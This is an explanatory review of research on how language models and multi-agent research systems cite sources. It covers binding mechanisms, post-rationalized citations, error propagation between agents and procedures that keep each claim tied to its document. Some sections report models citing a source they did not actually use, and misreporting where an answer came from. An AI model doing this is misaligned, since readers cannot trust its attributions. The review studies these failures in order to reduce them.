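Researchers call keeping track of which facts describe which things *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* using short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To answer that Bob lives in Bangkok, the model must associate Bob with Thailand.

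As a model reads, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an *activation*, which it updates layer by layer. Feng and Steinhardt found that when a text pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the activations for Alice and France carry matching tags, and those for Bob and Thailand carry a different matching pair. The model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his. The activation for a country *c* in pair *k* is roughly *f*(*c*) + *b*(*k*), where *f*(*c*) represents the country and *b*(*k*) is the tag.

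To test this, they swapped the two countries' tags inside LLaMA-30B without changing the text. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the people's tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Adding random numbers of the same overall size had almost no effect.

When Feng and Steinhardt made the two tags nearly identical, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. If models tag findings by document in the same way, they should confuse documents with similar tags. But these experiments used two or three pairs in short artificial texts and did not test whether similar documents get similar tags.

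In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on longer lists, with 20 groups in the form "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They found that a model can answer a question such as "What does Tim love?" in three ways. It can identify Tim's group as the fourth and retrieve the item from that position (*positional* retrieval), look for the item attached to the name Tim (*lexical*), or follow a pointer that leads directly to "tea" (*reflexive*).

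A model combines all three. Gur-Arieh and colleagues approximated the score it gives to the item in group *i* as:

score(*i*) = *w*₁ · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*₂ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*₃ · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval point to, and the *w*s are weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, so lexical and reflexive retrieval each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, so positional retrieval also favours the neighbouring groups. The curve is widest in the middle of the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.44 for predictions from position alone.

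The researchers also put filler sentences between the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, lexical retrieval weakened, and positional information nearly disappeared for the first half of the list except the first group.

If models keep track of documents in this way, they should make more citation errors for documents in the middle of a long context, often citing a neighbouring document instead. Similar documents should also lead to errors, because lexical retrieval needs words that appear in only one of them. All three trial reports contain the drug's name, so only details such as "400 adults" or "over 75" would distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test either prediction on citations.

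Later evidence supports only part of this. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models lists that paired names with one-word tasks, then asked for one person's task. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer. For each of 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, they recorded the list length at which accuracy had dropped more than halfway from its single-pair level to chance. The median was 3 pairs for models with pre-2023 training methods and 16 for newer ones. Adding 256 tokens of unrelated text after a list of eight pairs reduced accuracy from 27–96%, depending on the model, to 10–31%.

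But when these models were wrong, they gave a neighbour's task no more often than chance. They were also no more likely to confuse names with similar activations, once the researchers accounted for position. The unrelated text may explain why the results differ from those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The names were all different, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models handle three reports that share most of their vocabulary.

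### How one small model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss studied the second step, writing the citation, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They adapted PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked the model each question twice with the same instructions. In one run, the document contained the answer, as in "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was a distractor, a sentence of the same form about something else. The model was supposed to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise answer from memory without a citation.

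They then used *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run into the other and measuring how much the output changes. Here, the output was the model's leaning towards a citation, measured as before by its preference for an opening bracket over a full stop. When they copied from the relevant run into the distractor run, the effect was:

effect = (patched preference − distractor preference) / (relevant preference − distractor preference)

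An effect of 0 means that the copied activation changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the preference for citing. The results suggest a process with three stages:

1. **Early layers match names.** The model adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document and carries it to "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet copying the activation at that one word was enough to restore or break the citation. The activation seems to mark Uganda as something the document mentions.
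2. **Middle layers (10 to 20) combine many signals.** Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single component usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that several checks all have to succeed before the model cites.
3. **Late layers make the decision.** They gather these signals at the end of the answer and raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

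The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important, as it should have been if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation may come from a separate process that relies heavily on matching names.

That shortcut would be of little use with the three blood-pressure trials, because every report names the same drug. This is an inference, since the experiment had only one document and one possible marker. It shows how the model decides whether to cite, but not how it chooses between documents.

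Van Dort and Heuss also scaled the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 made the model add over 90% of the citations it had missed. Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but made the answers slightly less accurate.

They then tested the same components on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require information from several documents. A citation counted as correct only if the model cited every required document and no others. Strengthening the components raised the rate of correct citations from 0.1% to 2.4% and the share of answers containing the right text from 55% to 64%.

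The unmodified model answered more than half the questions correctly but almost never cited exactly the right documents. A missing citation, an incomplete set or a phrase such as "from Document 1" also counted as a failure, so this result doesn't show that the model usually cited wrong documents. The improvement may have come from citing more often rather than choosing better. On PopQA, strengthening the components had produced more correct citations but also slightly more unwarranted ones.

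A study of an 8-billion-parameter model can show that a language model is able to produce a proper-looking citation by a shortcut, but not that current frontier models use the same shortcut, or how often. Frontier models are much larger, may have been trained specifically to cite sources, and often reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to compare documents. Outside researchers cannot check by patching activations, because the companies do not release the models' internals.

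Research on binding gives some reason to expect similarities across models. Feng and Steinhardt found their tags in two unrelated model families, with clearer effects in larger models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same three methods in models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-5.4's citation accuracy fell as it searched more, which could be because it lost track of its documents, but there are other possible explanations.

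### When the answer comes before the citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *faithful* only if the model retrieved the cited document and that document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

One possible cause is *post-rationalization*, where a model answers from what it learned in training and then looks for a document to cite. The citation can then be wrong even when the answer is right. Suppose a model is asked, "What is the capital of Germany?" One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model already has the answer and searches for the word "Berlin", it may cite the document about nightlife.

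A model could make the same mistake with the blood-pressure trials. If it writes trial A's result from memory and then looks for a report containing the drug's name and "blood pressure", it may cite trial B, because both reports contain those terms.

To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for RAG, five passages for each question. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from an unrelated search, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

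The 55% figure is hard to interpret, because the model might have cited those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. In the control, the model cited all the passages it had already cited elsewhere, but with the planted words it cited only 79% to 90% of them. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the original claim, the planted words attracted 11% to 20%.

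Their main measure used retrieved passages that the model had not cited for the claim before the words were planted, so any citation afterward was due to the change. With the planted words, the citation rate was 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions answered from other web pages.

In one case from Khan and Bhuyan, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

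These results show that a few matching words can move a citation away from the right source, but not that the model answered from memory. It could have read the answer in the right passage and still used matching words to choose which passage to cite. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that because the altered passage contains the planted words, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not read a sample of cases to see how often that explanation fits. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, so their position may also have had an effect.

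Asking a model where its answer came from may not establish the source. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) gave models a document that named Tokyo as the capital of France and examined cases where they answered "Tokyo". It then replaced the models' internal record of the document with one about something irrelevant. The models still always reported that the answer had come from the document, even though they quoted the replacement when asked to repeat the document. Replacing the internal record of the question often did change the report. As in van Dort and Heuss's experiment, information about the source seems to be stored partly in the record of the question, so a model can report where an answer came from without consulting the document.

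### Position, similarity and labels

A document's position in the context can affect whether a model cites it, though not for every model. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tested models on 100 questions, presenting eight real sources for each in eight different orders. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's rate stayed between 57% and 59% at every position. For *What Gets Cited* (2026), Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar ran 252,000 trials with pairs of documents and six models. They found that position and relevance to the question had the most influence on which document a model cited first.

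Ordinary search results make the effect of position look larger than it is, because search engines put better pages first. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a GPT-5.4 agent research everyday questions. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those in fifth place. They then replayed the same conversations but swapped two pages that both supported the same fact. A page was 7.9 percentage points more likely to be cited in the higher position, but a separate confirmation test found no difference. Swapping two pages is usually a smaller change than moving one from first place to fifth, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even when Selvam and Ghosh reran identical inputs, 15% of decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

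A document's position can influence whether a model cites it, but these experiments do not show that position causes wrong-source errors. In *CITECHOICE*, either page was a correct source for the shared fact. For position to explain an error, a model would have to cite an early document for a claim that only a later one supports.

Similar documents make it easier for a model to state the wrong fact. *GT-FENG* (2026) asked 11 models for amounts set out in legal articles that had changed over time. When the models could search the current versions, 66% to 80% of their wrong answers matched an amount found only in a version that did not apply to the question. The share depended on how fully the researchers had documented the articles. Coincidence doesn't explain these matches, because 59% to 91% of wrong answers, depending on the model, matched some version of the article in question, compared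 with 7% to 12% when the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions.

However, a search of current versions may never have given the model the older text it needed. The results therefore show that models copy from a near-duplicate, but not that they confuse two near-duplicates when both are in the context. The results are also about wrong answers rather than wrong citations. When similar documents agree, citing either can be correct. Yuan and colleagues found that in 102 of 196 questions from MMDocRAG, two or more candidate passages supported the same fact.

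There is more direct evidence that labels unrelated to a document's content can cause wrong citations. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, gave models sets of documents in which only one contained the answer, and labelled each document as written by a human or by AI. In one comparison, the document with the answer was first labelled AI and the others human. Swapping the labels raised GPT-4's citation precision (the share of cited documents that contained the answer) from 59.7% to 65.9% and Llama 3's from 45.4% to 57.2%. The texts stayed the same, so the labels must have changed which documents the models cited. Some citations that counted as wrong may have supported background details, and both models are old.

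### Memory and training

What a model learned in training can also compete with the documents it reads. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave models a document that contradicted the models' training. Models were highly receptive to a coherent false account when it was the only outside source, but less receptive to a document in which the researchers had only replaced a name.

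This competition can change an answer, but whether it causes many citations to the wrong source is conjecture. Huang describes an experiment with a system called ASTUTE RAG that labelled retrieved passages separately from text the model had written from memory. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 points on another. Losing track of what came from memory therefore doesn't seem to have caused many wrong answers in that system, but the experiment did not measure citations.

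Training might encourage wrong citations if it rewards fluent text with a citation after every sentence but doesn't check that each citation points to the right source. A wrong citation would then receive the same reward as a correct one. This is plausible, but these studies did not test it. Khan and Bhuyan tested a related idea by comparing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents built from it and trained with rewards for correct answers.

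On the planting test, none of the agents was detectably better than the original model. One of them, R-Search, was worse by 3.0 percentage points on one of the four sets of questions. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 points. The agents also had to use passages they had not searched for themselves, so the result may not apply to their normal use. The result suggests that rewarding correct answers does little to improve citations. The original model already had the problem, so the result does not suggest that training caused it.

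Instructions can create similar pressure. Khan and Bhuyan told the models to end every sentence with exactly one citation, or else reply "I don't know". Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model could leave out the citation when it answers from memory, but Khan and Bhuyan's rule didn't allow this. Repeating the test with optional citations would show how many of the wrong citations came from that rule.

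## How citations go wrong between the steps of a research system

In a deep research system, a claim may pass through three or four models before a reader sees it, and each can lose or change the claim's citation. Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors through three open-source systems. In all three, the orchestrator, which assembles the final report, introduced more than half of the errors that reached the reader. Hirsch and colleagues did not count wrong-source errors separately, but in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) did. They found that six systems credited between 7% and 21% of their claims to the wrong retrieved document on a deliberately difficult set of questions.

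### What the agents hand to one another

Hirsch and colleagues studied three systems, AI-Q (from NVIDIA), MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The systems' searchers either copy short passages from web pages, called snippets, or write summaries. Their researchers turn this material into notes for the orchestrator. AI-Q also has a planner, which drafts an outline, and MS-Agent has a reporter, which writes the first draft one chapter at a time.

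The link between a claim and its source changes form along the way:

| System | Searcher's output | Researcher's output | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Snippets with page addresses, and one summary of the top three results for each query | Notes with numbered markers, each with its own reference list | Newly numbered citations |
| MS-Agent | A summary and excerpts for each page | Notes with ID codes and a list of source addresses | Web citations, which the orchestrator has to look up from the codes |
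| TrajectoryKit | A summary of one page | Text without markers | Numbered links |

In AI-Q, the marker [2] can refer to trial A in one researcher's note and trial B in another's, so the orchestrator has to renumber the citations. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, an ordinary program then compares the cited URLs with a list of the pages the system retrieved and removes any that don't match. This check catches most invented links, but it doesn't catch a citation to the wrong retrieved page.

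The 12 mmHg result could lose its source like this:

1. The searcher copies "a fall of 12 mmHg" from the report of trial A and keeps the address with it.
2. A researcher reads snippets from trials A and B and writes, "The drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg. In patients over 75, the fall was 5 mmHg [2]." The marker is for trial B, and trial A's has gone.
3. The orchestrator copies only the first sentence into its draft.
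4. In a final edit, the orchestrator notices that the sentence has no citation. The nearest marker in the note is trial B's, so it adds that.
5. The program finds trial B's address on the list and keeps the citation.

A reader could tell that the citation was wrong by comparing the final report with the three trial reports, but would need a log of what each agent received and wrote to identify which agent was responsible.

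### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues used such logs to compare each agent's output with the text it had received. They assumed that this text was accurate and correctly cited, so that an agent would not take the blame for mistakes it inherited. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, examined one sentence at a time:

1. It looked for every passage in the agent's inputs that supported the sentence. If the passages together did not fully support it, the error was a *hallucination*.
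2. It set aside the passages that had no citations. If the rest did not support the sentence, the error was *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looked for the sentence's own citations. If there were none, the error was *uncited output*.
4. It kept only the passages whose citations all appeared with the sentence. If these did not support the sentence, the error was *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence was correct.

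The only test snippets needed was whether the full page supported them, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

Here is how the method would classify the orchestrator's sentence "The drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg":

| The 12 mmHg result in the researcher's note | Orchestrator cites | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Trial B | Hallucination |
| Present, without a citation | Trial B | Uncited input reliance |
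| Present, citing trial A | Nothing | Uncited output |
| Present, citing trial A | Trial B | Insufficient citations |
| Present, citing trial A | Trial A | Correct |

The category "insufficient citations" normally covers swapped markers, but it also covers citations that are correct but incomplete. One researcher's note stated that PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release that gave only the dollar figure. The percentage came from other documents, so the note needed another citation. In a case closer to a swap, AI-Q's report credited figures on central banks' reserves to one World Bank document, although the note they came from cited a different one. Hirsch and colleagues do not separate the two kinds of case, so their study does not show how often claims were credited to the wrong source.

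The judge would also label the swap in the five-step example differently. The researcher had already dropped trial A's marker, so the judge would stop at "uncited input reliance" without checking whether trial B was the right citation.

### Which agents make the mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 tasks from *DeepResearch Bench* and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent from each task, for a total of 110 to 200 sentences per agent.

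| System | Agent | Model | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, snippets | Tavily search service | 3.8% |
| | Searcher, summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% |
| | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% |
| | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% |
| | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% |
| | Searcher, summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% |
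| | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% |
| | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% |
| | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% |
| | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% |

The agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had one mistake in 110 sentences, while AI-Q's summaries of everything a query returned had mistakes in 62.0% of sentences. But different models wrote these summaries, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of combining documents. TrajectoryKit's single-page summaries had mistakes in 14.9% of sentences, which suggests that the model matters too.

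We also learn little about misplaced citations from the contrast. A summary of one page has only one possible source. The researchers attributed each sentence in AI-Q's summaries to all the pages behind it, so the 62.0% must consist mainly of content that the pages did not support.

Citation mistakes were more prominent at the orchestrator. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researchers but 31% of those by its orchestrator, and in MS-Agent the share fell from 92% to zero. Hirsch and colleagues suspect this is because both orchestrators run on stronger models than the other agents. TrajectoryKit used the same small model for every agent, and most of each agent's mistakes were hallucinations.

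### Where the errors in the final report began

Many of the agents' mistakes never reach the reader, because the orchestrator leaves out much of what the other agents write. Hirsch and colleagues therefore also worked backwards from each sentence in the final report that its cited documents did not support. They checked the orchestrator first. If it had represented its inputs correctly, they checked the agent that had supplied the supporting passage, and so on until they found a mistake.

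AI-Q had a citation recall of 58.7%. Its orchestrator caused 84.7% of the errors in the report and its researchers caused 14.8%, even though the orchestrator made mistakes less than half as often as the researchers.

The order of the tests explains part of this. In the five-step example, the error would count against the orchestrator because it used an uncited sentence, even though a researcher had lost the marker. If the researcher had itself attached trial B's marker, the orchestrator could have copied the sentence faithfully and passed. This happened with some figures on pension funds' investments in infrastructure, which a researcher took from other documents but credited to an OECD report. So the 84.7% is the share of errors that the orchestrator could have avoided with the information it had.

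In AI-Q, about 30% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations and 48% were sentences without any citation. That leaves roughly 22% for the two labels that would normally include swapped citation markers.

MS-Agent's recall was only 28.5%. The orchestrator was the origin of 52.6% of its errors, and the reporter was the origin of the rest. Nearly all the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and some arose because the report cited MS-Agent's internal note codes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's recall was 7.1%. All its errors began at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it.

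These breakdowns are approximate because the judge model makes mistakes. Two people independently labelled each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreements. The method's label exactly matched theirs for 76% of the sentences. Nobody made this comparison for the other two systems. The shares may also be out of date for AI-Q, since NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a later version in which a separate agent writes the final report.

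Other evidence points to the last stages. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, labelled the harmful steps in 2,790 runs of two other agent systems, counting any unsupported or mistaken judgment that affected the answer. Relative to how often each kind of step occurred, making decisions and writing the final answer were much riskier than searching, which was fairly safe. They also found errors in 36.9% of the runs with a correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the research behind it was sound.

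### How often the right source was available

Zhan and colleagues ran the cross-source check that Hirsch and colleagues' study lacks. When a claim failed against the documents it cited, they tested it against everything the system had retrieved. If something there supported it, they counted it as misattributed, and otherwise as fabricated. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the misattributed claims as a share of both kinds:

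| Deep research system | Fabricated | Misattributed | Misattributed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 50% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 56% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 45% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 67% |

Perplexity fabricated the least but misattributed more than it fabricated, and Salesforce's open-source system misattributed twice as much as it fabricated.

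The rates are probably higher than a typical user would encounter. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of their 100 questions because two other research agents had done badly on them, and altered the remaining 25 so that they had no answer. Their definition of misattribution also covers more than citing the wrong source. It would include a claim that needed both its cited document and another one, even though the citation was only incomplete. Some of their checker's matches may also be false, because it had so many retrieved documents to search. The checker was right 95.2% and 87.3% of the time on two standard sets of claims.

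However, the percentages cover claims from every stage of the research, including intermediate claims that may not have had citations. Misattribution could account for a larger share of failures among the cited claims in the final reports.

### Keeping the source through a hand-off

A model can recognise that a source is unreliable and still fail to pass that information on. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 sets of web pages that all repeated a claim from one unreliable source. When asked directly, the model recognised the problem in 97 sets. When it summarised each set and then answered a question from the summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 cases. Attaching the model's own verdict to the summary reduced this to 3.

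These were unreliable sources rather than swapped citations, and each hand-off involved a single claim. But a citation marker is also information about a source, and a summary can drop it. Explicit labels can spread mistakes too. In another test, models given a wrong verdict followed it in 159 of 164 cases. An orchestrator might copy a researcher's wrong marker in the same way.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through chains of five small open models, each of which summarized what it received. When every agent in a chain used the same model, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning to the end. When each claim travelled with a structured record of its source, evidence and history, 97.0% did. Some of this improvement may have come from the structured format itself encouraging the models to copy.

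Most agents returned the record intact more than 80% of the time, but in a chain of different models, Mistral 7B did so in only 64.6% of cases. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for literature reviews, shows what can happen when agents rewrite information instead of looking it up. Four documents from the same review gave the number of included papers as 114, 117, 125 and 123.

Adding hand-offs does not always increase unsupported claims. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that a hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 along chains of three models, though factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers, rather than only the latest summary. Similarly, *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that most of the loss in agents' hand-offs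 came from summarizing summaries, and that writing each summary from the original record prevented it. That study was about rules the agents had worked out, not citations.

Hirsch and colleagues tried something similar in AI-Q by giving the orchestrator the raw snippets in place of the researchers' notes. Separately, they kept the notes but added an instruction not to use information without citations. They tested both changes on 50 tasks:

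| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| No uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without a noticeable loss of quality. The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain much of that gain. The snippets improved precision more, perhaps because each one comes from a single page and keeps that page's address.

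The instruction may also have replaced some missing citations with wrong ones. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors as a whole fell only from 70% to 60%. The other two citation labels, which can include swapped markers, therefore grew from about 22% to 47% of its errors. The total number of errors also fell, but probably not by enough to explain this growth. Precision rose, so a large increase in plainly wrong citations is unlikely, but a developer who adds such an instruction should still check a sample of the new citations against their sources.

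## Writing a synthesis so that each claim keeps its source

A writer working from several similar documents has to remember which finding came from which. It is safer to record the source of every finding first and then write only from that record. The procedure is the same for a person, a single model or a team of agents:

1. Give every document its own label, and keep that label throughout the project.
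2. Read one document at a time and enter its findings in a table, with the exact passage, the population and the label.
3. Choose the rows for a sentence before writing it.
4. Write the sentence from those rows and cite them.
5. Cite no source that isn't in the chosen rows.

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly by measuring how often the cited passages support the text. Their results don't show how many wrong-source errors the whole procedure would prevent.

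### Extracting findings one document at a time

Labels take almost no effort to add. A number is enough for a program, but descriptive labels such as "Trial A (400 adults)" and "Trial B (over 75)" are easier to tell apart when the reports share most of their vocabulary. Keeping labels fixed also avoids the renumbering that AI-Q's orchestrator has to do. Labels should leave out irrelevant details, because Abolghasemi found that marking documents as human-written or AI-written changed which ones models cited.

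For the three blood-pressure trials, the table might look like this:

| Row | Document | Population | Finding | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Trial A | 400 adults | Blood pressure fell by 12 mmHg | "In 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg." |
| B1 | Trial B | 60 patients over 75 | Blood pressure fell by 5 mmHg | "In 60 patients over 75, the drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg." |
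| C1 | Trial C | Patients on the drug | 8% became dizzy | "Dizziness occurred in 8% of patients." |

The writer combines rows A1 and B1 into the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg in 400 adults [A1] and by 5 mmHg in 60 patients over 75 [B1]." Each marker directly follows the result it supports. If both markers came at the end, a program that checked whether the sentence's numbers appeared in the cited rows would find them all, even if the writer had swapped some between the two results. The table has no row for dizziness in patients over 75, so the writer has no basis for a claim about it.

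A model that reads only trial B's report can't copy the 12 mmHg from trial A's. Knauer and colleagues' results also support this step, since their models made few mistakes with one study at a time and many more when combining studies. The population should have its own column because the models that Romanov and colleagues tested usually copied the right number but often misidentified what it measured.

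*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that follows a similar procedure for news articles. A model reads each article separately, writes out its claims, and copies the passage behind each one. An ordinary program then searches the article for that passage, allowing small differences, and drops the claim if it can't find a match. The program found 97% of the passages copied by the main model and about 90% of those copied by the open model Llama 3.1 70B.

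This check keeps invented quotations out of the table, but a row can still be wrong. Guan points out that the model may misread the passage, or add the wrong name, date or place when it rewrites the claim so that it makes sense by itself. With clinical reports, the model may also confuse a trial's own results with those of another trial. If the introduction to trial B's report mentions that trial A found a fall of 12 mmHg, the model could enter that as trial B's result, with a genuine quotation from the right file. The table should therefore also record whether a finding is the document's own.

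The main drawback of CAMS is computing time. It costs about eight times as much as asking a model for the summary directly, and takes 65 seconds longer. But people needed 9 seconds to check each of its claims, compared with 31 seconds when the citations pointed to whole documents, so the time saved makes up for the extra computing time after about three checked claims. CAMS may not be worth the expense for a summary that nobody will check.

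### How much of each document the model should read

Many systems save money by giving the model only the start of each document or a short extract. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, tested how this affects citations. A model with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. Chaganti varied how many characters of each source the model received, and whether the sources came from a search or from the papers human authors had cited on the same question.

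| Characters of each source | Claims supported, sources from search | Claims supported, authors' own sources |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Most of the gain came from increasing the length from 400 to 800 characters (roughly 65 to 130 words). A different automatic judge also found a clear improvement, although the two judges disagreed about a quarter of the claims. Giving the model the authors' own sources did not improve support, so finding better papers would not have fixed this problem.

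The experiment covers one small model, and no person checked the judges' verdicts on these briefs. The model always received the beginning of each source, so the gain may come from reading past the abstract. Chaganti also notes that an earlier study, *WebCiteS*, found worse citations when models received full pages instead of selected snippets. Reading one document at a time avoids some of this conflict, because the model can receive a whole report without the others in its context.

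### Choosing the evidence before writing the sentence

*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method in which the model chooses its evidence before writing. The model copies relevant passages from the documents, groups those that belong in the same sentence, and then writes one sentence per group. The passages in each group become that sentence's citations.

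They compared this with a prompt that asked the same model, an early version of Gemini, to write and cite whole documents in one step. Human annotators checked the results:

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of several documents | One step | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries of several documents | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers to questions | One step | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
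| Answers to questions | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Choosing the evidence first cut checking time by about half for summaries and 40% for answers, but it left summaries less well supported, partly because a whole document can support far more than a short passage. About 42% of the unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. A table should therefore store a sentence or two on either side of the key passage.

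The model in this experiment still had the text around the chosen passages while it wrote. In CAMS, the model that writes the summary receives only the selected claims, each with an identifier, and must end every sentence with the identifiers it used. Guan ran both methods on the same news articles. Annotators judged 89% of the claims from CAMS fully supported, compared with 82% for Slobodkin and colleagues' method and 68% for a model that wrote and cited in one step. CAMS also checks and repairs its sentences, so its higher score can't be attributed entirely to writing from the table.

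The table can also help when sources disagree. On a set of news stories with conflicting reports, CAMS presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Slobodkin and colleagues' method. It attributed each side to its source with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for their method. Attribution accuracy is closer than the other figures to a measure of wrong-source errors, and at 73%, many such errors could still occur.

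Writing each sentence from its own rows can make the text choppy. Slobodkin and colleagues found that about 30% of sentences connected better with the rest when the model could also see what it had already written. But including the earlier text puts other trials' figures back into the context, so there is a small trade-off between coherence and reliable attribution.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

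Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards on four datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B for nearly every method. They recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes work. In their human evaluation, the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% when citations were added during writing.

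Their detailed results give weaker support for this advice, because the methods differ in more than timing. The closest comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval:

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
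| REASONS | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Correctness combines precision and recall, measured against a list of the right citations. Citing while writing had higher correctness on three of the four datasets, though by only one point on REASONS. Citing afterwards had better coverage on all four, but it is unclear what coverage measures. Saxena and colleagues define it almost the same way as recall, yet they report 78% coverage and 9% recall for citing afterwards on LongBench-Cite.

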